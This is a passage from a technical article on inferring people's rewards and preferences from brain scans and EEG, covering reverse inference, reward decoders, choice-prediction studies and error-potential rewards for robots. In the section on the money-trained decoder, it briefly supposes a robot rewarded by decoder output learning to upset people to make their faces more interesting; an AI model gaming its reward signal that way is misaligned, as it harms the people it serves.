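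Inactivity in the region is even weaker evidence. The region was inactive in 81 percent of the language comparisons and 92 percent of the others, so inactivity lowers an even chance that the task involved language only to 0.47. The result also depends on the size of the region the researcher examines. Poldrack's figure is for a cube 20 millimetres wide. The Bayes factor is 4.5 for a 4-millimetre cube there and 1.7 for a 40-millimetre cube.

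Some brain regions are active in so many studies that their activity is weak evidence for any particular mental state. A New York Times article took activity in the insula as a sign that people love their iPhones. Yarkoni's blog post *the New York Times blows it big time on brain imaging* quotes Poldrack's reply that the front of the insula is active in nearly a third of all imaging studies. Even if it were active in every study of love, the Bayes factor for love could not be much more than 1 ÷ ⅓ = 3. Poldrack's slides *Inferring mental states from neuroimaging data* quote another article that took insula activity as a sign of disgust at the politician John Edwards. Researchers' interpretations are not much more consistent than journalists'. Cao and Reimann's *Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience* (2020) lists more than 50 fMRI studies of consumers and how each interpreted activity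 in the brain regions it reported. Insula activity is interpreted as predicted loss in one study, as reward in another, and as addiction and love in a third.

### The Bayes factor for reward

In 2010, two researchers reviewing the use of brain scans in marketing searched BrainMap in the same way for reward and the nucleus accumbens.

| | Reward task | No reward task |
|---|---|---|
| Accumbens active | 27 | 59 |
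| Accumbens not active | 41 | 1,224 |

The accumbens was active in 39.7 percent of the reward studies and 4.6 percent of the others. This gives a Bayes factor of 8.6, so activity there is much better evidence of reward than activity in Broca's area is of language. Accumbens activity raises a 0.5 prior probability of reward to 0.90.

But a prior probability of 50% is usually too high. Poldrack points out that researchers usually resort to reverse inference when the task does not directly manipulate the process of interest, and in those cases the prior is low.

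| Probability before the scan | After activity in Broca's area (language) | After activity in the accumbens (reward) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Only 5 percent of the studies in the database used a reward task. Of the 86 studies that found accumbens activity, 27 (31 percent) used a reward task, and the other 59 used tasks that the database did not class as rewarding.

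The factor of 9 is also uncertain. With so few reward studies, sampling error alone could put it between about 6 and 13. The reviewers warned that journals prefer positive results and that studies define reward differently, and they expected accumbens activity to be a poorer guide to what someone likes outside the laboratory. Publication bias probably inflates the estimate, because researchers who study reward look for accumbens activity and are keen to report it, while those who study memory may not look there. If the true rates were 30 and 8 percent, for example, the Bayes factor would be less than 4.

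The estimate also concerns published studies, most of which average over a group, whereas reward inference requires information about one person. A region can be active in the group average without being active in most individuals. *Effects of working memory and reward reactivity on externalizing behaviors* maps where individual participants in a large American study of child development had significant activity during the incentive delay task. No point in the cortex was significantly active in more than about 5 percent of participants while they anticipated a reward, or in more than 10 percent when they received feedback. The corresponding maximum in a memory task was 40 percent. The reward figures exclude the striatum, where one would expect more overlap, but include the vmPFC.

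Even a very high Bayes factor for the presence of reward would leave most of the reward function unknown. The database sorts studies by whether they involved reward, so a prize of one dollar counts the same as a prize of fifty. The activity also doesn't identify what the reward is for. Suppose the accumbens of the woman in the bakery queue becomes active. She may have smelled the pastry or seen a friend, and both are rewards. The factor of 9 raises the odds of each equally relative to no reward, so it doesn't show whether she comes for the pastry or the company.

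### Narrowing the question

Defenders of reverse inference reply that researchers seldom need to consider every possible mental process. Hutzler (2014), in *Reverse inference is not a fallacy per se*, proposed calculating the probabilities within a single task. Many processes that activate the accumbens elsewhere cannot occur in a given task, so accumbens activity during that task may be far more informative than it is across the whole database. Poldrack (2013), responding to the earlier online version in *Is reverse inference a fallacy?*, accepted the analysis but objected that researchers almost always use reverse inference in tasks where they do not know what to expect, and rarely have earlier data from a very similar task.

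Reward inference can sometimes meet Hutzler's condition. A company that wanted to score short jokes could calibrate a decoder on thousands of short jokes and use it only for those. A household robot can't meet it, because it needs rewards for situations nobody chose in advance. Fixing the task also tends to make the scan less necessary. In an experiment where people win money, the prior probability that they experience reward may be 0.9, and accumbens activity raises it only to 0.99.

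The philosopher Edouard Machery suggested comparing two named hypotheses instead of comparing one with all its alternatives. If X and Y are the only serious candidates, the evidence is

P(Z | X) / P(Z | Y)

and it does not matter how many other processes activate the region. This suits reward inference well, because behaviour has usually eliminated most candidates already. The woman at the bakery comes either for pastry or for company, so the researcher needs a response that differs between those two, and can ignore how it behaves during mental arithmetic. The weakness is that both candidates may be wrong. If she really goes to the bakery out of habit, the ratio will still favour one of them.

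Calzavarini and Cevolani, in *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience*, distinguish strong reverse inference, which is meant to justify a conclusion, from weak reverse inference, which only picks out a hypothesis worth testing. A reward label requires the strong kind, because a false label would go straight into the reward function. The weak kind could still save a researcher a good deal of time. If the researcher suspected from the scan that the woman cared about company, he could offer her home delivery and see whether she kept walking. If he was wrong, he would have wasted only one experiment.

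### Decoding from thousands of studies

Poldrack's search relied on categories as broad as "language" and "attention", which are unlikely to match how the brain divides its work. Later databases, such as Neurosynth, are larger and finer. Neurosynth automatically collects brain coordinates from published articles, along with terms from their abstracts. In *Decoding brain activity using a large-scale probabilistic functional-anatomical atlas of human cognition*, Rubin, Koyejo and colleagues (2017) fitted a statistical model to 11,406 Neurosynth studies. The model learned 200 topics, each pairing a brain area with words that tend to accompany activity there. About half of the topics were clearly interpretable. One linked the ventral striatum to reward and another linked the vmPFC to valuation, although the researchers had not specified either link in advance.

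Their model also lets the researcher set a prior by describing the task. The description shifts the model's inference, since activity in the left frontal lobe may mean something different when someone is reading than when they are controlling an emotion. Rubin and colleagues acknowledge that decoding from such databases sacrifices precision for breadth and produces coarse, very uncertain inferences.

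Large databases are also easy to misread. Lieberman and Eisenberger used Neurosynth to argue that the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex is selective for pain. Yarkoni, who developed Neurosynth, argued in *Still not selective* and an earlier post that nothing in the database supported their main conclusions.

Menuet, Meudec and colleagues (2022), in *Comprehensive decoding mental processes from Web repositories of functional brain images*, tested how well these methods work on a study not used to train them. They used whole brain maps instead of lists of coordinates, which discard most of the information in a scan. They trained a neural network on 26,000 maps from an online repository, then used it to predict which mental processes were involved in 6,500 maps from a separate project. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a map involving a process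 gets a higher score for that process than a map that does not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

The network scored 0.71 and Neurosynth 0.58 on the terms they had in common. Rubin and colleagues' model scored 0.53 on a slightly different set, where the network scored 0.73. Better labels for the training maps raised the network's scores to about 0.8 but barely improved those of the other two methods. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the older methods, because their much larger vocabularies often used different words for the same process. Still, a method that scores 0.53 is of little use for reading an individual map, even if its topics look sensible. The network decoded some processes particularly well, including reward and punishment, but did badly on working memory and on thinking about other people's minds.

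### A decoder trained on money

A decoder for reward has to produce a number. In the simplest kind, the prediction is a weighted sum of the voxel readings x₁ to xₙ:

ŷ = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Researchers train the decoder by choosing the weights w and the constant b so that its predictions come close to known labels, such as the amount of money won. A scan has tens of thousands of voxels and a typical study has a few dozen people, so many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly by fitting noise. Researchers therefore test the decoder on people it was not trained on. In five-fold cross-validation, they divide the participants into five groups, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each group has been tested once. They can still overestimate the decoder's accuracy if they try many versions of the analysis and keep the one with the best score, so new data from another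 laboratory are a better test.

*A multivariate brain signature for reward* (2023) reports the most thorough test of this kind for reward. The researchers trained a decoder on 39 people who won or lost five euros in the incentive delay task. They gave it two brain maps from the same person, one for wins and one for losses, and counted how often the map for wins got the higher score. An accuracy of *a* in such a test corresponds to a Bayes factor of *a*/(1 − *a*) in favor of the higher-scoring map being the one for wins.

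| Test | People | Accuracy | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same task, people left out of training | 39 | 92% | 11.5 |
| Another version of the task, other people and scanner | 12 | 92% | 11.5 |
| Guessing whether a card is high or low, for money | 1,084 | 73% | 2.7 |
| Success or failure without money | 39 | 92% | 11.5 |

Impressively, a decoder trained on monetary outcomes recognised success that paid nothing. In the card game, however, the Bayes factor fell to about the level of Poldrack's language example. The game's design may explain part of the drop, because two of the eight guesses in each block of wins ended in a loss or a neutral result, and two in each block of losses ended in a win or a neutral result.

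The decoder was much better at distinguishing gains from losses than at measuring the size of either. In the second test, it could not reliably distinguish a large gain from a small one, or a gain from nothing. In the card game, its scores correlated at only 0.21 with the amounts of money. Outcomes of zero tended to get slightly positive scores, so a score of zero did not indicate a neutral outcome. A reward function built from these scores would show that the woman likes pastry and dislikes queuing, but not whether she likes pastry enough to queue for it.

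Each map also averages many trials. An accuracy of 92 percent means the average difference between the two scores is 1.4 times its standard deviation. If each map averaged 20 trials with independent errors, this ratio would be 1.4/√20 ≈ 0.31 for a pair of single trials, and the accuracy would be about 62 percent. A robot that learned from single moments would get evidence of roughly that strength, a Bayes factor of 1.6 per comparison.

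To test whether the decoder responded to any strong emotion, the researchers showed people disgusting and neutral pictures. Its scores did not distinguish the two, which is some evidence that it does not simply track salience. However, happy and unhappy faces both raised the score. The researchers suggest that when people are only watching, the decoder may detect that they are seeking information. A robot rewarded by its output might then learn to upset people because this made their faces more interesting to watch.

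*Precision Imaging for Intraindividual Investigation of the Reward Response* applied the same decoder to 44 sessions with four people, each scanned about twice a week. Its scores were more repeatable than the average activity of the ventral striatum, but the intraclass correlation was only 0.10 to 0.35. The two halves of a run agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.58 for anticipated rewards, so measurement noise was not the main reason for the low repeatability. Mood and alertness explained about 20 percent of the variation in a person's scores for anticipated money, and 31 percent in one case. As with the responses that weaken from run to run, the scans alone cannot show whether the reward itself changed with mood or whether only k, the link between reward and signal, changed.

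### A decoder inherits its labels

Training on different labels produces a different decoder. In *A mesocorticolimbic signature of pleasure in the human brain* (2023), Kragel, Treadway and colleagues trained a decoder to detect pleasure, using ten studies of music, food, erotic images, money and social contact, with 18 studies of pain, negative emotion and mental effort for contrast. They then tested it on four new studies.

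| Comparison | AUC of the pleasure decoder |
|---|---|
| Pleasant or neutral drink | 0.80 |
| Humorous or plain captions for cartoons | 0.82 |
| Cue for five dollars or for one | 0.68 |
| Winning or losing money | 0.68 |

A decoder trained on monetary gains and losses had the opposite profile, scoring 0.85 on winning or losing money but failing to separate the pleasant experiences from their controls. The new studies had only 13 to 26 people each, so the individual figures are rough. Even so, "reward" evidently covers at least two things that fMRI can distinguish. An agent trained with one decoder would seek pleasant experiences such as jokes and good drinks, while an agent trained with the other would seek money, and the scans don't determine which goal is right.

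Kragel and colleagues also have some evidence that their decoder tracks pleasure itself. They applied it to scans of 19 people who had taken either a placebo or naloxone, which blocks the brain's opioid receptors. Naloxone reduced both the pleasure people reported from erotic images and the decoder's response to those images. Its effects on responses to money were smaller and not significant. If the decoder had only learned what erotic images look like, the drug should not have changed its output.

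The dependence on labels is a mathematical fact about training. If y is the label and x the scan, a decoder that minimises its average squared error approaches E[y | x], the average label for scans like that one. Suppose the label is the true reward r plus a bias b. The decoder then approaches

E[r | x] + E[b | x]

More data brings the prediction closer to this sum but does not remove the second term. If annotators overrate long answers, and long answers produce a recognisable pattern of brain activity, a decoder trained on their ratings will overrate long answers too. A decoder trained on the choices of people who eat cake from habit will classify them as wanting cake. Brain data can correct a bias in the labels only if the bias cannot be predicted from the scan.

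A decoder can also succeed by using something that merely accompanies the label. Menuet and colleagues found that their network detected face recognition mostly from brain activity associated with the right hand, because people in those experiments pressed a button to answer. The network also confused perceiving emotion with perceiving faces, since most of the emotion experiments showed faces. Both shortcuts worked on new studies because those studies contained the same associations. Testing on other laboratories' data guards well against fitting noise, but not against associations created by practices common to the whole field.

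Reward experiments also resemble one another, since most pay money, show the result on a screen and ask people to press buttons. The money-trained decoder drew on the dorsal striatum and vmPFC, as one would hope, but also on the right occipital pole, which is part of the visual cortex. It may therefore have partly learned how wins and losses looked on the screen. Its success with unpaid feedback suggests that this isn't the whole explanation, though that task also displayed its results. A better test would reverse the usual associations, for example by showing gains in red and losses in green, or by letting people win by withholding a response.

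### Inverse reinforcement learning is also a reverse inference

Poldrack notes that this problem affects any inference from something observable to a mental process, from behaviour as well as from brain scans. Chandler (2025), in *Inferring Mental States from Brain Data*, gives the example of a smile, which does not prove amusement because people also smile under stress. People interpret smiles fairly well because they have a lifetime of experience with what smiles can mean.

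IRL also relies on reverse inference. The planner maps a reward function to behaviour, and the algorithm infers the reward function from the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that many pairs of planner and reward explain the same behaviour, which is an extreme case of the problem that many processes activate the same brain region. Anyone who rejects brain data merely because interpreting it requires reverse inference would have to reject IRL for the same reason.

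Behaviour can still be much stronger evidence than a brain scan. Suppose a woman who wants something from the bakery goes there on 90 percent of mornings, and a woman who wants nothing goes on 50 percent. Each walk then has a Bayes factor of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 in favour of her wanting something, and ten walks in a row have a factor of 1.8¹⁰ ≈ 357. Ten walks are easy to observe, and no decoder comes close to that factor from a single scan. But the walks don't help distinguish whether she wants pastry or company. Each has a factor of 1 for that question, so even a factor of 2 from a scan would be useful.

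Some existing results suggest that a scan could address that question. Kragel and colleagues found patterns specific to social pleasure in the vmPFC and patterns specific to pleasure from pictures of food in the insula. Nobody has yet used these patterns to find out why someone keeps going to a shop, and they come from groups, so they might not hold for her. But choosing between two named hypotheses is much easier than measuring reward on a scale.

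Poldrack recommends combining scans with behaviour, as do Cao and Reimann. Poldrack's example is an experiment on moral dilemmas, including personal ones such as whether to push one person off a bridge to save several others. Brain activity suggested that personal dilemmas engage emotion. People also took longer to call the act appropriate than inappropriate in these dilemmas, while the opposite was true of impersonal ones. One would expect the longer times if people had to overcome an emotional reaction to approve of the act. Fewer explanations fit both the brain activity and the response times than fit either alone.

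Multiplying the two Bayes factors is valid only if the scan and the behaviour are independent given the reward and the planner. A decoder trained on a person's own choices breaks this condition. If the man who eats cake from habit provides the training labels, his decoder will give cake a high score because he chose it, and a researcher who combines that score with his choices will count the same evidence twice. The labels need to come from situations where the reason for a choice is fairly clear, such as a thirsty person reaching for water. A decoder trained on those situations must then also work for cake, and its accuracy can fall in that step, as it did from 92 to 73 percent between two games played for money.

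## Experiments that predict choices from brain scans

If a scan can replace behaviour as evidence of preferences, it should show what people prefer before they have chosen anything. Several experiments have tested this by showing people goods in the scanner, asking them to choose later, and counting how often the scan predicts the choice. Accurate predictions would mean that scans can supply evidence about situations where nobody has observed the person's choices. They would not show whether a person chose from desire or from habit.

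### Preferences from passive viewing

*Neural Random Utility* (Webb, Levy and colleagues, 2019) reanalysed a 2011 experiment by Ifat Levy and colleagues. The researchers showed 12 people 20 goods, including CDs, books, posters and five lottery tickets. Each good appeared 12 times over about an hour. The researchers measured activity in the parts of each person's striatum and medial prefrontal cortex (a larger area that includes the vmPFC) that had responded more to winning a gamble than to losing one. People learned only after the scan that they had to choose between every pair of goods twice, which made 380 choices each. The researchers predicted that people would choose whichever good had produced the stronger average signal.

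Predicting that people would choose the good with the stronger signal was right for 56 percent of choices using the medial prefrontal cortex and 55 percent using the striatum, compared with 50 percent using a control region in the visual cortex. The 56 percent narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). Accuracy was higher when the two goods' signals were ranked further apart, reaching 83 percent for the goods with the strongest and weakest signals. But each person had only one such pair, so the 83 percent represents about 20 of 24 choices.

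On one of the 12 presentations, people also chose between the good and a sum of money. Levy and colleagues left these trials out of the analysis, but the choices may have led people to consider every good as a possible purchase throughout the session. Smith, Bernheim and colleagues (2013) raised this concern in *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices* and removed all choices from the scan. Their hungry volunteers looked at 100 snacks, three times each, knowing only that they would have to eat some of one snack. Afterwards, 17 of them were unexpectedly asked to choose one snack from each of 50 pairs, with each snack in just one pair.

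Smith and colleagues started with all of the roughly 45,000 grey-matter voxels instead of picking brain regions in advance. They used LASSO, a form of regression that sets most weights to zero and so keeps only the most useful voxels. They fitted a separate model for each person and cross-validated it by leaving out two of the 50 choices at a time. The predictions were right 61.3 percent of the time, which corresponds to a Bayes factor of about 1.6 per choice.

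The researchers put each snack in only one pair because of an earlier mistake. The first ten volunteers had chosen from 200 pairs in which snacks were repeated, and the model's accuracy was well over 80 percent, which the researchers thought was too good to be true. Suppose someone picks almonds over biscuits and biscuits over crisps. Among 45,000 voxels, some will by chance have responded only to almonds and others only to crisps. The model can use those voxels to identify the snacks, learn each snack's rank from the choices, and correctly predict almonds over crisps without detecting value. A reward decoder trained on one person's choices could do the same, and its accuracy would then come entirely from the choice data.

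Accuracy averaged 61.3 percent but varied widely between people. For nine of the 17, the model did significantly better than chance, averaging 68.2 percent. For the other eight, it averaged 53.5 percent. Sorting people by their results exaggerates the difference, but by chance alone only about one person would have been in the first group. Smith and colleagues suggest that some people may not have paid attention to the pictures.

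In both groups, the model gave the choice it predicted an average probability of about 73 percent. For the successful nine, this was close to its actual accuracy, and predictions that were 10 percentage points more confident were about 8 points more accurate. For the other eight, confidence had no relation to accuracy. A researcher who accepted the model's probabilities for those eight would assign each prediction a Bayes factor of 2.7, when the true figure was about 1.15. Over ten independent predictions bearing on the same question, the researcher would calculate a combined factor of about 17,000 instead of about 4. Anyone using such a model as evidence about reward would first have to test it on each person's own choices.

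Accuracy fell when Smith and colleagues used only the ventral striatum and vmPFC. They point out that attention and arousal also tend to rise with value, so voxels elsewhere in the brain help predict choices. Using those voxels to produce reward labels is risky because they may track salience instead of value.

### Cars and food packages

Researchers have reported higher accuracy in some experiments. In 2010, Anita Tusche and colleagues showed people pictures of cars, which some of them saw only while busy with another task, and predicted whether they would later say they were willing to buy each one. *Appearance Matters* (Van der Laan, De Ridder and colleagues, 2012) reports that these predictions, based on activity in the insula and medial prefrontal cortex, were 70 to 82 percent accurate. If the brain evaluates products that people are not attending to, a researcher could collect labels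 without asking anyone to concentrate on the options. But nobody in this experiment was really buying a car, and Smith and colleagues note that people answering hypothetical questions usually overstate what they would pay, so a scan that predicts the answers may not predict purchases.

Van der Laan and colleagues tested whether the method works for everyday choices, where the options are much more alike. Twenty women chose between two packages of the same biscuit or dairy product, one of which emphasised health. Brain activity predicted the choice with an accuracy of up to 61.2 percent. The researchers trained a separate decoder on a small sphere around every voxel, and the highest accuracy among thousands of decoders is usually an overestimate. One of the predictive areas, the middle occipital gyrus, processes visual information, so the decoder there may have picked up how the packages looked.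 The women also made their choices in the scanner, seconds after seeing the packages, so the experiment provides little evidence about preferences when people aren't choosing.

### The neural random utility model

Accuracy near 60 percent could mean that people's preferences are vague, or that the scan records them badly. Webb and colleagues built a model to separate these possibilities and applied it to Levy's data. In the model, vᵢ is the neural activity that represents the value of good i, and it fluctuates from one moment to the next. A person chooses good i over good j when

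vᵢ + ηᵢ > vⱼ + ηⱼ

where η is noise in the process that compares the values and produces a response. The scanner does not record v directly. On each presentation, it records

Bᵢ = b + kvᵢ + μᵢ

where b is the baseline, μ is measurement error, and k is the link between value and signal. The researcher averages B over the 11 usable presentations of each good and subtracts one average from the other:

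d = B̄ᵢ − B̄ⱼ = k(v̄ᵢ − v̄ⱼ) + (μ̄ᵢ − μ̄ⱼ)

The baseline cancels out, so its arbitrary zero does no harm here. If all the noise follows a normal distribution, the probability of choosing good i is

P(i) = Φ[(d/k − e)/σ]

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. For example, Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(1) is 0.84. The neural variability, σ, is the standard deviation of the noise inside the person, which combines fluctuating values and η. The last term, e, is the error in d, converted into units of value. It comes from the scanner, the choice of voxels, and any mismatch between someone's values during 11 presentations and their usual values.

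Leaving out e makes the brain signal look less important than it is. When two goods produce very different readings, part of the difference is usually error, so the true values are closer together than the readings suggest. Choices therefore seem to depend only weakly on the signal. In ordinary linear regression, the bias is

estimated effect = true effect × V / (V + E)

where V is the variance of the true differences and E is the variance of the error. If the two are equal, the estimate is half the true effect. If E is nine times V, it is a tenth.

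This bias does not arise in forward inference, where the scan is the outcome the researcher is trying to explain. Noise in an outcome makes the estimated effect less certain but does not push it towards zero. This helps explain how the vmPFC can track value in many experiments and still predict individual choices poorly.

A single wrong prediction could be due either to e or to the person's own variability. Levy's design separates the two because people chose from each pair twice. There is only one d for each pair, so e is the same both times, while the neural noise is new each time. If a woman picks the book over the poster and later picks the poster, her own variability must be responsible. If she picks the book both times although the poster produced the stronger signal, the more likely cause is an error in the reading. The joint probability of her two choices, y₁ and y₂, is

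P(y₁, y₂ | d) = ∫ P(y₁ | d, e) P(y₂ | d, e) p(e) de

Webb and colleagues assumed that e is normally distributed around zero with standard deviation σₑ, and found the k and σₑ that made the recorded choices most probable. People switched in only 9.3 percent of pairs. A predictor that knew what each person usually chose would have been right about 95 percent of the time, so inconsistent preferences cannot explain a score of 56 percent.

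### How large the error is, and what it contains

The estimated error was about 4.7 times the neural variability in both the medial prefrontal cortex and the striatum. Since 4.7² is about 22, error accounted for 22/23, or over 95 percent, of the variance. Allowing for this error made the estimated effect of the brain signal about five times larger. Webb and colleagues regard 4.7 as an upper bound because the model treats the errors in different pairs as independent, although all pairs that include the book share the error in its reading.

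The estimate for the visual control region, where activity did not predict choices at all, was almost the same, at 4.76. There is a mathematical reason for this. If the scan contained no information about preferences, the chance that a person's two choices from a pair differ would be

arccos(ρ)/π, where ρ = σₑ²/(σₑ² + σ²)

A switching rate of 9.3 percent then gives σₑ = 4.75σ. The figure of 4.7 therefore depends almost entirely on how consistent people were. The term e includes every stable preference that the signal missed. The medial prefrontal cortex may represent those preferences clearly while the scanner blurs them, or they may be absent from the region's average activity.

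More scanning helps only if the errors are independent and average out. In that case, reducing them to the size of the neural variability would take 4.7² ≈ 22 times as many presentations, or about 240 per good instead of 11. Levy's one-hour session for 20 goods would become 22 hours. People would probably be tired of the goods by then, which would change the values the researcher was trying to measure.

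The lottery tickets provide a check, because nearly everyone prefers an even chance of $30 to an even chance of $10, and Levy's participants chose accordingly. Without the correction for error, the model predicted from data on the medial prefrontal cortex that larger prizes would raise demand by only about 2 percent, and from data on the striatum that they would raise it by 5 percent. With the correction, the figures were roughly 10 and 20 percent, which still greatly underestimate the preference.

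More encouragingly, people switched less often between goods whose signals were further apart, a pattern that did not appear in the visual region. The signal therefore contains some information about how strongly a person prefers one good to another, which a reward function needs and can't get from a simple ranking.

Webb and colleagues also compared the scan's predictions with predictions based on each good's price and Amazon star rating. With a separate k for each person, the scan predicted 58 or 60 percent of choices, depending on the scoring method. Price and stars predicted about 65 percent, and all three together predicted about 70 percent. Price and stars are the same for everyone, so the improvement suggests that the scan adds information specific to each person. The scans cost roughly $50,000. The researchers calculated these scores on the same choices they used to fit the model,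 though they report that the results held up when they set half the data aside.

The improvement from 56 to 60 percent came from reversing the sign for three people whose estimated k was negative, meaning that their signal appeared to fall as value rose. None of the three estimates differed reliably from zero, and once the sign is reversed, these people's scans are no longer evidence independent of their choices.

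### Changing preferences and mistakes

The neural variability, σ, combines two kinds of randomness. Values fluctuate, so a person may want different things at different times. The comparison between values is also noisy (η), so a person may fail to choose what they want at that moment. Suppose a man makes tea on eight mornings out of ten and coffee on the other two. If his values fluctuate, he wanted coffee on those two mornings, and a robot that always served tea would disappoint him. If he reached for the wrong jar, the robot should always serve tea. His choices are the same in both cases, but reward inference has to separate them because fluctuations in value belong to the reward function and mistakes to the planner.

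A scan could in principle do this. If the researcher knew the values at the moment of each choice, the only randomness left would be the noise in the comparison:

P(i) = Φ[(vᵢ − vⱼ)/σ_η]

where σ_η is the standard deviation of that noise. Levy's data cannot separate the two kinds because the scans came before the choices. Scanning people as they chose would remove that obstacle, but the researcher would have to rely on a single reading. If 4.7 is the right figure for an average of 11 readings and the errors are independent, the error in one reading is √11 times larger, or nearly 16 times the neural variability.

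Webb and colleagues cite research on perception suggesting that less than 10 percent of the randomness in choices arises after the brain has evaluated the options. If the same is true of consumer goods, most inconsistent choices reflect real changes in what people want, as Zylberberg and colleagues argued for snacks. Extending the result to consumer goods is a large assumption, because perceptual tasks have correct answers, unlike a choice between a book and a poster. The model also assumes that the average value of each good stays the same between the scan and the choices. If someone permanently loses interest in the book during that time, the model treats the change as measurement error.

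### Scanning people or asking them

Researchers who can scan people can usually also ask them what they like. Knutson, Rick and colleagues compared the two methods in *Neural Predictors of Purchases* (2007). While being scanned, 26 people each saw a product, then its price, and then decided whether to buy it. Purchases were more likely when the nucleus accumbens responded strongly to the product and when the medial prefrontal cortex responded strongly to the price. They were less likely when the price activated the insula. Together, these signals predicted 60 percent of decisions in cross-validation.

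After the scan, people reported how much they liked each product and what they would have paid for it. Knutson and colleagues used a pseudo-R², which is 0 for a model that explains nothing and approaches 1 for a perfect one, to measure how well each set of data explained the purchases. It was 0.105 for the brain data, 0.528 for the reports and 0.533 for both. Adding the brain data to the reports therefore made a statistically significant but very small improvement. The comparison may favor the reports, because people gave them after deciding what to buy and may have adjusted them to match.

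In *The role of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex in automatic formation of impression*, Ito, Yoshida and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem by collecting the ratings days before the choices. Forty young adults looked at the faces of people they were going to meet at speed-dating events while in a scanner, and then rated them. At the events, they talked to each person for three minutes and chose at least half of them as people they wanted to talk to again. Activity in the vmPFC had risen with how much they liked a face. Their ratings predicted whom they chose, but activity in the vmPFC and ventral striatum did not.

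An earlier study by Zerubavel and colleagues found that both regions predicted how much people would later like each other, so the evidence is mixed. Ito's participants saw each face only once in the scanner, which made the individual readings very noisy. Forward inference succeeded in these participants, but prediction failed.

### When the scan beats behaviour

Brain scans have predicted what large groups will do better than behaviour has. In *When Brain Beats Behavior*, Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson (2017) scanned 30 people as they decided whether to give money to 36 documentary films on Kickstarter, a website where a project is funded only if pledges reach a target by a deadline. Weeks later, they checked which films had reached their targets. They then repeated the study with 32 other people and 36 new films.

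| What the researchers predicted | Ratings and other behaviour | Selected brain regions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's own funding decisions | 86.4% | 57.8% | 85.7% |
| Success on the website | 52.9% | 59.1% | 56.5% |
| Success on the website, repeat study | 55.8% | 61.1% | 59.3% |

People's answers predicted their individual decisions far better than their brain scans did, and adding the scans to the answers did not improve the predictions. Neither the ratings nor the funding decisions of the people in the scanner predicted success on the website, but the average activity in their nucleus accumbens did. A model that used activity from the whole brain correctly forecast 67 percent of the outcomes in the main study.

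The forecasting accuracies are weaker evidence than they appear. With 36 films, 67 percent means 24 correct forecasts, and coin tosses would do at least that well about 3 percent of the time. In the repeat study, 22 of the 36 films missed their targets, so predicting failure every time would also have been right 61.1 percent of the time, but Genevsky and colleagues compared their result with 50 percent. Their regressions are better evidence, since accumbens activity was significantly related to success in both studies.

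Genevsky and colleagues suggest that the accumbens reflects an early emotional response that many people share, and that people then weigh more personal considerations before they decide. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, which they associate with this later stage, predicted individual decisions but not success on the website. The pattern varies between markets, however. In earlier studies, activity in the accumbens predicted song downloads, but activity in the medial prefrontal cortex predicted calls to a health helpline.

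On this account, the signal predicts a crowd's behavior because it leaves out individual tastes. Suppose a film's value to someone is the sum of a shared appeal, which varies between films with a variance of 1, and a personal taste with a variance of 9. Shared appeal then explains 10 percent of the variation in what any one person wants. Averaging over 30 people divides the variance of the personal part by 30, so shared appeal explains 1/(1 + 9/30), or 77 percent, of the variation in the average. A scanner that measured only shared appeal would therefore predict the average well but any one person's wants poorly. Smith and colleagues likewise predicted a group's average liking for new snacks more accurately than individual choices, even when they included the eight people for whom the individual predictions had failed.

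A film's success also depends on factors outside anyone's reward function, such as the size of its funding target and how many people hear about it. A film can reach its target even if only a small minority of those who see it contribute, so a high forecast does not imply that a particular viewer, or even most viewers, would want to pay for it.

A shared response could still inform the prior, P(r), in the joint likelihood for someone who has never been scanned and whose preferences are otherwise unknown. The person's own ratings and choices, which the crowdfunding results suggest are much better evidence of what an individual wants, would then correct that prior.

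## Systems trained on brain signals

Engineers have trained robots and game-playing programs on brain signals since at least 2010. Most use electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages through electrodes on the scalp. EEG detects a response within a fraction of a second, avoiding the delay of blood-based signals, but it measures deep regions such as the ventral striatum poorly. Engineers usually decode the error-related potential, a brief change in voltage when a person notices a mistake, their own or a machine's. *Robot Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based reward signals* proposed in 2010 to use this potential as a robot's reward, to avoid having to write a reward function or type in a score after each attempt.

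### From an observed mistake to a reward

In *Teaching brain-machine interfaces as an alternative paradigm to neuroprosthetics control* (2015), Iturrate, Chavarriaga and colleagues hoped to build artificial limbs that learn from their wearer's reactions. Twelve volunteers watched three devices: a cursor on a row of nine squares, a simulated robot arm, and a real arm that pointed at positions on a transparent panel.

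Each volunteer first watched about 350 moves towards known targets, and 20 percent of the moves were deliberately wrong. Compared with correct moves, wrong ones produced a positive voltage peak after about 300 milliseconds and a negative one after about 500. A linear classifier learned to tell the two kinds of move apart. This calibration took 25 minutes on average.

The device then had to find a target that only the volunteer knew. After each move, the classifier labelled the volunteer's EEG as "error" or "correct", and the device received a reward of −1 or +1. It used Q-learning, with all estimates starting at zero and a learning rate of 0.1, so the first move changed the estimate for that action to 0.1 if it was decoded as correct or −0.1 if it was decoded as an error. The device moved at random at first, then relied increasingly on its estimates.

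| Device | Decoder accuracy | Targets reached in 100 moves | Targets reached by random moves | Final route length (shortest = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 73.8% | 12.4 | 2.3 | 1.19 |
| Simulated arm | 72.5% | 12.5 | 2.3 | 2.00 |
| Real arm | 74.3% | 12.8 | 2.3 | 1.97 |

The arms did about as well on two targets that had not appeared during calibration. The classifier could not distinguish which way a device had moved, so it was probably not just detecting eye movements. Its accuracy also stayed steady as the devices improved and mistakes became rarer, which is some evidence that the signal reflected the volunteer's judgement and not just how unusual a move was.

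### How decoding errors affect learning

With an accuracy of 74 percent, the device can still learn which move is better because random errors average out. If the decoder is right with probability q whatever the move, the average reward is 2q − 1 for correct moves and 1 − 2q for wrong ones. With q at 0.735, these averages are +0.47 and −0.47. Learning is slower than it would be with perfect labels.

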